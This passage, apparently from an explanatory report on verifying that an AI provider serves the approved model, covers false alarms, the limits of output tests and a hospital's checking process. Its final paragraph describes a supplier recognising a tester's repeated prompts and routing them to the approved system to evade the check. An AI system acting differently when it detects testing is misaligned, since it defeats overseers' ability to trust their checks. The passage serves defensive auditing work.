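A detected difference can have many causes, so even a correct alarm may not be evidence of new weights. In December 2025, Project VAIL's service raised an alarm about the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes in the log probability study altered the text of the tokens but not their probabilities, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer.

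The size of a difference is also a poor guide to its importance. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate relationship between their distance measure and the change in programming scores. After an alarm from an output test, the hospital would need to ask the supplier what had changed, compare manifests and rerun its medical questions.

### Changes that a test does not reach

A result of "no difference" applies only to the requests the tester sent. The one-token test would miss a setting that makes long replies stop earlier, because the first token could stay the same. If the hospital sent "x" under the base model's name, it would learn nothing about the booking adapter. An instruction that applies only to messages about knee pain might never affect the test. Su and colleagues' theorem implies that detecting rare changes can require enormous samples.

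The tester may also reach a different system from the one patients use. During OpenAI's rollout of GPT-4o in April 2025, different users got different versions at the same time, so a test account could have stayed on the old one. A dishonest supplier could do this deliberately by recognising the hospital's repeated prompts and sending them to the approved system. The hospital can make this harder by sending realistic booking requests from ordinary accounts at irregular times, but it would then need many more requests.
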